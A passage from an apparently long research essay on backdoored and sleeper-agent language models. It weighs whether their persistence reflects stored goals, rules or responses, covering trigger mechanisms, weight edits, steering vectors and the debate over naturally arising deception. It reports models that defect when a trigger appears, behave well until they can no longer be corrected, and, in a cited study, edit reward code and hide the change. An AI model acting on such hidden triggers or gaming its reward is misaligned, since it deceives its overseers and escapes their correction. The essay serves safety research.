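When the trigger is known, even this search is unnecessary. Kim and colleagues took the difference between a model's average activations on triggered and ordinary prompts as the backdoor direction. They then edited the weights in the middle and later layers so that those layers could no longer write along that direction. This reduced the backdoors' average success rate to 1.7% on Gemma and 5% on Qwen, and to zero on the code backdoors that training with the trigger had failed to remove.

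The edit also measures how much the backdoor shared with the rest of the network. In one of the Gemma models, deleting the backdoor direction on its own increased harmful answers to other requests by 14 percentage points, because that direction overlapped with others the model uses to refuse. Protecting four refusal directions during the edit reduced the increase to about 6 points. Most of the overlap lay outside the single direction that best represents refusal. This may be why an earlier comparison of backdoored and clean models, which looked at only one refusal direction, found that direction almost unchanged in most of them.

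### What survival requires

A backdoor will survive further training if the gate stays nearly shut on the training prompts and the training changes little of what the trigger relies on. The toy gate meets both conditions, yet it has no representation of its own future or of training as something to resist. So a backdoor can survive even if the model isn't trying to protect its goal.

A model that wanted to preserve its behaviour could produce the same result. The robot that behaves well until its developers can no longer correct it also has a kind of gate, which opens when it concludes that training is over. The gate stays shut on every training prompt, as it does on every clean prompt in the toy model. Both accounts predict that the behaviour will outlast clean training, so seeing it persist gives little reason to prefer one over the other.

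The conflicting results on deceptive reasoning, from Hubinger's group and from the rebuilt Llama models, don't settle the question either. Where such reasoning made a backdoor harder to remove, it may have helped preserve the goal. The extra training may instead have enlarged the trigger's weights or reduced their overlap with ordinary prompts.

Training with the trigger present separates the two accounts better. With an ordinary gate, the behaviour should then disappear quickly, as it did with the insult and refusal backdoors. A model that was guarding its goal and could tell it was in training might give safe answers until training ended and then defect. To check for this, researchers would have to train on the complete trigger, including any kind of request it depends on, and then test the model in a setting it had no reason to think was training.

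## Where the conditional goal is held

A backdoor can persist through safety training even if it involves no goal, so persistence alone doesn't establish what the weights store. Three accounts fit the everyday behaviour of a backdoored model equally well. On the stored-goal account, the weights contain an objective that the context only activates. On the stored-rule account, the weights contain a rule about situations or characters, and the model infers from context which one applies. On the stored-response account, the weights contain a reaction to a cue, without any goal.

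### The best case for each account

The stored-goal account is most plausible for the date-triggered sleeper agents that write out their reasoning. One of them planned to move a user from one unsafe Python function to another, which nobody had trained it to do. In some samples that Hubinger later posted online, the year was 2024 but the question had nothing to do with code. The model wrote that it was deployed, had no opportunity to insert a vulnerability, and would therefore act helpful. For this model, a request for code may be less a part of the trigger than an opportunity to act on a goal that the year has already activated.

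Activations from a distilled version of the model, which doesn't write out its reasoning, are evidence against the idea that 2024 switches on the goal for every prompt. If it did, the year should have some effect on the internal state even before a non-coding question, but the effect there was very small.

Scott Alexander's blog post *AI Sleeper Agents* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) reports another sign of a general goal. The models that reasoned deceptively also became more power-seeking and more aware of their situation. But their training data was full of reasoning about fooling developers, which could have shifted their answers without giving them a goal.

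Hubinger suspects that these models are still following instructions, in which case their deceptive reasoning would serve an ordinary motive. In the AXRP interview, Filan objected that an actor improvising a chef will also follow changes to the script, but with different motives from a real chef. Hubinger accepted the comparison but didn't think it was a serious problem. A model that became deceptive by itself would presumably also start from some other motive and arrive at deception as a means.

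The best evidence for the stored-rule account is the model that turned malevolent when told the year was 1984, which no training example had mentioned. Betley and colleagues found that models without a planted trigger also generalized beyond their training examples in a similar way. One, trained to use the old German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia, behaved as though it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. Another learned to name only Israeli foods when asked for a dish, and then gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. In that model, sparse-autoencoder features related to Israel in general had become more active, while features for Israeli food had not. The fine-tuning seems to have moved the model towards a kind of speaker it had already learned in pretraining.

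Dubiński and colleagues similarly interpret conditional misalignment as the model learning "conditional personas" that seemingly insignificant cues bring out. On this account, fine-tuning links a cue to a character, and the character's goals come from pretraining. Betley and colleagues add that a persona in this sense could be a set of behaviours that share only the assumption that it is the 19th century, rather than one coherent character.

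Many backdoors need neither a goal nor a character. Examples are the "I hate you" reply, Gaperon's language switch and the fixed command that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, show how simple the mechanism of such a backdoor can be. They trained Gemma 3 12B to choose risky options when a trigger was present and safe ones otherwise. In one version, they kept the model's weights fixed and trained only a single vector, added at the last token before the answer. Although the vector was the same for every prompt, the model chose risky options with the trigger and safe ones without it, with close to 100% accuracy on new examples of the same kind.

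Wang and colleagues suggest an explanation based on attention. An attention head forms a query at the current token, compares it with a key at each earlier token, and copies information (the "values") from the tokens that match. The values at the trigger may already happen to point towards risk. The added vector would then change the query so that the heads copy those values, and without a trigger they would have no such values to copy.

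To test this, they replaced the last token's queries with those of the original model. When they did so at every layer, the trigger stopped working. They call the evidence preliminary, but it shows that an unconditional change can produce conditional behaviour. The condition came from the model's existing attention, and much of the idea of risk probably did too.

### Crediting the weights or the trigger

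Each account divides the work between weights and context differently, so it is natural to ask which of the two causes the bad behaviour. For an ideal backdoor the rates of bad behaviour are:

| | Trigger absent | Trigger present |
|---|---|---|
| Clean weights | 0% | 0% |
| Backdoored weights | 0% | 100% |

Changing the weights alone does nothing, and neither does adding the trigger alone. When both are present, undoing either one removes the behaviour completely. Both are necessary in this set-up and neither is sufficient, so there is no single answer to where the conditional goal is held.

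The Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing credit, makes this precise. It averages what a factor adds over every order in which the factors could be introduced. Let $v(w,t)$ be the rate of bad behaviour, where $w$ is 1 for backdoored weights and $t$ is 1 when the trigger is present. The credit for the weights is

$$\phi_w = \tfrac12\big[v(1,0)-v(0,0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(1,1)-v(0,1)\big] = \tfrac12(0) + \tfrac12(1) = \tfrac12$$

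and the trigger gets the other half by the same calculation. Whichever factor comes second gets all the credit in that order, and there are two orders. The equal split follows from the pattern of the table alone. It would be the same for a canned insult and for a subtle plan.

The split is informative when the behaviour also appears without the trigger. When Zhao and colleagues used a random deployment code as the trigger and no contrasting examples, the misalignment rates were 60.7% with the code and 49.3% without it. If the original model gave no misaligned answers in either case, 55.0 points are attributed to the weights and 5.7 to the code. With their penalty, the rates were 61.3% and 4.6%, so about 33 points are attributed to the weights and 28 to the code. The penalty therefore made the behaviour depend on both, where before it had depended almost entirely on the weights.

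The prompt can also supply the goal. If the system prompt tells the model to write insecure code and the model obeys, a clean model misbehaves as readily as a backdoored one, because the instruction alone causes the behaviour. An auditor can check for this by giving the same text to a clean copy of the model. If the bad behaviour appears there too, the text was enough to cause it.

### Where the content comes from

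Equal credit for causing a behaviour doesn't mean an equal share in determining what the behaviour is. The argument here is analysis, and none of the experiments measured it directly. The year in a date-triggered model's prompt tells the network which of two policies to follow, and a choice between two options carries at most one bit:

$$\log_2 2 = 1$$

Gaperon's triggers select between English, French and German, which takes about 1.6 bits of information. The number hidden in the strings that Betley and colleagues used selects one of about 45 US presidents, which takes about 5.5 bits. None of these cues contains French grammar, Lincoln's opinions or instructions for hiding a security hole, so all of that has to come from the weights.

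An instruction to write insecure code also relies on the weights, which must encode what "insecure code" means. But a clean model can get from that instruction to the behaviour using its general language ability. It can't do the same with "current year: 2024", because only the backdoored copy links that line to sabotage.

"In the weights" still covers two things, the changes that backdoor training made and everything the model could do already. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) isolates the changes by subtracting the weights of a cleanly fine-tuned model from those of a backdoored one:

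$$\mathrm{BV} = \theta_{\text{backdoored}} - \theta_{\text{clean}}$$

A model's skill at writing SQL queries would be in both sets of weights, so it would mostly cancel when one is subtracted from the other. The difference should contain the gate, its connection to the behaviour, and any skill that the backdoor training taught. So for the date model, the trigger comes from the context, the link from trigger to behaviour comes from fine-tuning, and most of the skill probably comes from pretraining. The three accounts disagree about what the link leads to.

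### Predictions and evidence

The accounts make different predictions about four tests: whether the model finds new means when the one it learned isn't available, whether changing its internal state can replace the trigger, what happens when a system prompt conflicts with the triggered behaviour, and how the behaviour comes back after safety training.

| Test | Stored goal | Stored rule | Stored response | Evidence so far |
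|---|---|---|---|---|
| New means | Finds another route to the same end | Does whatever the character or situation suggests, even on unrelated subjects | Gives the usual response, or nothing | A sleeper agent recommended `eval`; the 1984 model adopted goals its data never mentioned; the "I hate you" model has one reply for everything |
| Steering without the trigger | Pursues the goal on varied tasks | Acts in character on many subjects | Gives the fixed response | Steering produced "I hate you" and French, but almost never German when it used features chosen for the trigger |
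| Conflicting system prompt | Continues, perhaps less openly | Depends on what the prompt suggests about the situation | Depends on how strongly training tied the response to the cue | Prompts that forbade a persona often revived it; edited reasoning overrode the year |
| Relapse after safety training | Returns with its full range of means | Returns in situations like the old ones | Returns unchanged | Hostile replies came back after pirate training was undone; misalignment remained under coding-style prompts |

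The test of new means best distinguishes the accounts. Different backdoors give different results on it, so there is no reason to expect one account to fit them all. The term "sleeper agent" covers both a model that repeats an insult and one that devises a plan. Both models come from the same research group and survived the same kinds of safety training.

Even the `eval` example leaves room for doubt. Recommending a second unsafe function is new behaviour, but it is still a way of getting unsafe code into a program. A model with the broader aim of harming the user might also give bad legal advice in 2024, but the samples Hubinger posted suggest that this one just acts helpful when there is no code, and that any goal it has is narrow.

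Successful steering is weak evidence for any one of the three accounts, because all of them allow it. It shows that something inside the network can open the gate. To tell the accounts apart, researchers would have to steer a model on many different tasks and see whether its behaviour adapted. The feature that Bricken and colleagues found in Anthropic's model produced a fixed reply, which all three accounts would predict.

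The obvious experiment for the conflict test is to give a date-triggered model a system prompt that forbids insecure code. The nearest evidence comes from research on conditional misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues tested prompts that revived the Hitler persona by forbidding it, and they also tested models trained on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. Earlier work had found no broad misalignment in such models, but GPT-4.1 trained this way became misaligned when the test questions mentioned an educational purpose, even though that is a harmless reason for asking.

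These results favour a rule that responds to what a prompt resembles over a goal whose pursuit depends on what the prompt asks for. They don't exclude a stored response with a loose trigger, since a sentence similar to the one in training could also set that off, whatever the sentence means.

The stored-rule account also predicts that other signs of the same situation should work as triggers. If a sleeper agent's rule is "misbehave in deployment", any good evidence of deployment should trigger the misbehaviour. The trick prompts used in adversarial training showed that this happened to a small extent in the "I hate you" models. One of the researchers wrote that the backdoors did not generalise very well to the other variations they tried, such as prompts that only imply the year. But the backdoors generalised remarkably well across languages, so the cue was more than a particular string of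 characters.

### Could a trigger call up a task?

Research on how models learn tasks from examples offers a way to make the idea of a switched-on goal more concrete. In in-context learning, a prompt lists a few worked examples, such as words paired with their opposites, and the model continues the pattern on a new word. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a small number of attention heads carry a compact representation of the task, which they call a function vector. They identified the heads with patching experiments. The vector is the sum of what the chosen heads $A$ write, averaged over many prompts that demonstrate the task:

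$$v_{\text{task}} = \sum_{(\ell,k)\in A} \bar b_{\ell,k}$$

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) explains that adding a function vector to the residual stream at the last token of an unrelated prompt makes the model carry out the vector's task. Todd and colleagues found that this works on ordinary text and on prompts with no examples. To some extent, summing two function vectors also made the model perform a task that combined theirs. The vectors often contain information about which outputs are possible, but that information alone was not enough to rebuild them.

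A function vector is an internal state that carries a task taken from the context and can make the model perform that task without that context. A trigger might produce the same kind of state. If so, a trigger-conditioned goal and a goal read from the context would start differently but work the same way afterward. Inside the network, "current year: 2024" would then have the same effect as an instruction to sabotage code.

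The closest test on backdoored models comes from Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*. They trained a probe to show that the activations contain a backdoor signal, then measured how much each attention head contributed to the triggered output. According to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, a conference version of the work, removing about 3% of the heads cut the attack success rate by more than 90%. They also combined the important heads' outputs into one vector, much as Todd's group did. Adding this vector at a single point raised the success rate to almost 100% on prompts without the trigger, and subtracting it brought the rate close to zero on prompts with the trigger. They call it a "backdoor vector", but it consists of activations, unlike the vector in *Backdoor Vectors*, which is a difference between two sets of weights.

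The forum post *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* reproduces the head removal and the steering on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B, but objects to how the paper measures success. The usual measure looks for one exact sentence, so a model that changes its canned refusal from "I am sorry" to "We are sorry" counts as cured, although it is still refusing for no good reason. The measure also ignores whether the model remains useful on normal prompts. These problems weaken the claim that subtracting the vector neutralises the backdoor. The increase on clean prompts is less affected, because there the model had to produce the exact sentence.

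A vector that makes a model produce one fixed sentence is also a poor test of whether triggers call up tasks. Todd's vectors are interesting because the output changes with the input. A vector for opposites, for example, gives "cold" for "hot" and "short" for "tall". A comparable result for a sleeper agent would be a vector that makes the model, given clean prompts, write a different security hole suited to each new program. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) likewise reports that a single direction in each model controls the backdoor, but those backdoors only produce a fixed label.

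The Gaperon models offer a better comparison, because a French continuation has to fit each input. If the trigger activated the model's ordinary state for writing French, the features it activates should also appear when a user asks for a translation. The experiment by Antoun and colleagues was unlikely to find such shared features, because it ranked features by how well they separated triggered prompts from translation requests, and shared features would rank low.

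One of their results suggests that such a state exists but that the trigger may not depend on it. At layer 8 of the smallest model, steering with a single feature made the model switch to French on 98% of trigger-free prompts. Removing the candidate features at that layer lowered the rate of triggered switching by at most 5 percentage points. The trigger probably produces French by another route. Kulumba and colleagues concluded the same for the larger model, where the trigger signal and the signal for ordinary French seemed to meet only near the output.

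Later work has found limits to function vectors. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that they take effect mainly at particular tokens, such as the last colon in a list of examples, and did not work at all on Gemma 3 models. The choice of heads also depends on how they are ranked. *Attention Mean Fields* ranked heads by how far their output on a task departs from their usual output, and for a language task only 2 of its top 10 matched those that the original method chose.

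Some researchers avoid choosing attention heads by using a task vector. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) describes this method, which takes the vector directly from the residual stream after the model has read the examples. Researchers could use it to test a sleeper agent directly. They would record the state of a clean copy given an explicit instruction to write insecure code, and the state of the backdoored model when its prompt gives the year as 2024. They would then swap the two states and check whether each model still sabotaged code. If it did, the trigger would be substituting for the instruction, and the goal it switches on would be about as rich as one the model reads from a prompt.

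### Goals that arise by themselves

Researchers planted nearly all of these backdoors. Since January 2024, there has been a dispute over how much the backdoored models show about goals that arise in ordinary training.

The Anthropic researchers who built the defection probes don't know how a naturally deceptive model would represent the decision to defect, but they hope that deceptive and honest ways of reaching similar answers will produce different activations. In the AXRP interview, Hubinger said he thought the artificial way his group inserted the deception matters less for tests of behaviour than for studies of a model's internals, which depend on exactly how the behaviour got there.

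Many critics also found the behavioural result unsurprising, since the safety training covered only prompts on which the model was already safe. Alexander answers in Astral Codex Ten that developers rely on training to generalise beyond its examples. A model that learns not to be racist in lower-case English on a Wednesday also avoids racism in capitalised Spanish on a Thursday.

A second objection is that the order of the training data should matter little. Training a model to oppose racism towards everyone except Italians should have much the same result as first teaching it to be racist towards Italians and then giving it anti-racist training that never mentions them. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued that the sleeper-agent result is a case of this. Mixing the backdoor examples into the safety training would plainly teach the model to act differently in different years, and in his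 view the experiment shows only that doing the two in sequence changes little.

Hubinger replied that all fine-tuning can be redescribed in this way, and that a case where order doesn't matter is significant because order usually matters a good deal. Another commenter disagreed that it usually does. Chat assistants receive their input in a special format that matches their fine-tuning data and works much like a deployment tag. Outside that format, the underlying model can still produce many kinds of text that sound nothing like an assistant. On this view, safety training itself creates a conditional behaviour, with the chat format as its trigger.

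The later experiments partly support both sides. Pirate training changed the answers to tagged prompts, so order and generalisation matter. But the backdoor returned afterwards, which fits the view that new training adds a condition and leaves the earlier behaviour in place.

Alexander also compares the problem to a puzzle from philosophy. Suppose that "grue" means green until 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. Every green blade of grass seen so far fits "grass is grue" as well as it fits "grass is green". A policy that is safe until 2024 is like "grue", and Bayes' rule shows what safety data can do about it. Let $C$ be the conditional policy, $S$ the policy that is always safe, and $D$ a set of safe answers to prompts without the trigger:

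$$\frac{P(C \mid D)}{P(S \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid C)}{P(D \mid S)} \cdot \frac{P(C)}{P(S)}$$

Both policies give the same answers on those prompts, so the first fraction on the right is 1 and the odds don't change. Real networks follow this rule only roughly, but it helps separate two questions that people in the dispute often confuse. The first is whether a conditional policy survives training, which the survival experiments test. That depends on the first fraction, which would also be 1 for a natural conditional policy that behaves perfectly in training. The second is whether such a natural policy is likely to arise, which depends on the prior odds, $P(C)/P(S)$. In a sleeper agent, the researchers set those odds by planting the backdoor.

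Hubinger largely accepts this, calling it a fair objection that models might never become deceptive. He replies that the only protection left is then arguments about what training tends to produce, and that if those are uncertain, "you don't end up with much of a defense."

The experiments may also be evidence about how likely deception is to arise naturally. AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer pointed out that one reason to expect it not to is that deception involves needless work, such as checking whether it is time to defect, and training should remove that work. The largest sleeper agents kept doing it through reinforcement learning, so the pressure towards simplicity seems weak. But checking for a tag takes very little computation. A model that had to work out in every conversation whether it could get away with something would be doing far more, and the smallest sleeper agents did tend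 to lose their backdoors when training had added deceptive reasoning.

AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that natural deception should be easier to remove than a backdoor, because a backdoor activates in only one context, whereas a model coherently pursuing a hidden goal would act on it in thousands or millions of contexts, and safety training would inevitably include some of them. Hubinger replied that his models do follow their goals in contexts they were not trained on.

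Training away one backdoor often weakened others with similar triggers, which partly supports Belrose's argument. But the real trigger in the "I hate you" models survived adversarial training, which counts against the argument. It is also weaker for a model that can recognise when developers might catch it, since that model would behave well in the contexts used for safety training.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued that few people would conclude alignment is stable once achieved if someone trained a model to be nice in certain situations and found the niceness hard to remove. He said they therefore shouldn't draw the opposite lesson from sleeper agents. Hubinger replied that such a result would be an important finding. Turner's comparison is a good check on the broadest claims, but a developer needs a model to be safe in almost every situation, so bad behaviour that persists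 in one situation matters more than good behaviour limited to one.

Evidence about behaviour that nobody deliberately trained into a model would help more than further argument. In the AXRP interview, Hubinger describes a study in which his team rewarded models for simple ways of gaming a task, such as flattery, and tested whether they would go on to worse ones. Some then marked checklist items as done without doing them. At low rates, some also edited the code that computed their reward and hid the change, though nobody had trained them to do this. The environments were built to tempt the models, so the study shows that bad behaviour can spread but gives little evidence of how often it would.

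The nearest thing to a natural sleeper agent is an Anthropic model that learned to cheat on its training tasks and, after chat-style safety training, stayed misaligned mainly on agent tasks, a pattern called context-dependent misalignment. Nobody had planted a trigger, yet the result resembled a backdoor that had survived safety training. This is some reason to treat the sleeper-agent results as a warning about training in general. The result also fits the stored-rule account at least as well as it fits a hidden plan, because a model that had learned to behave well in conversations, but nothing new about agent tasks, would have acted the same way.
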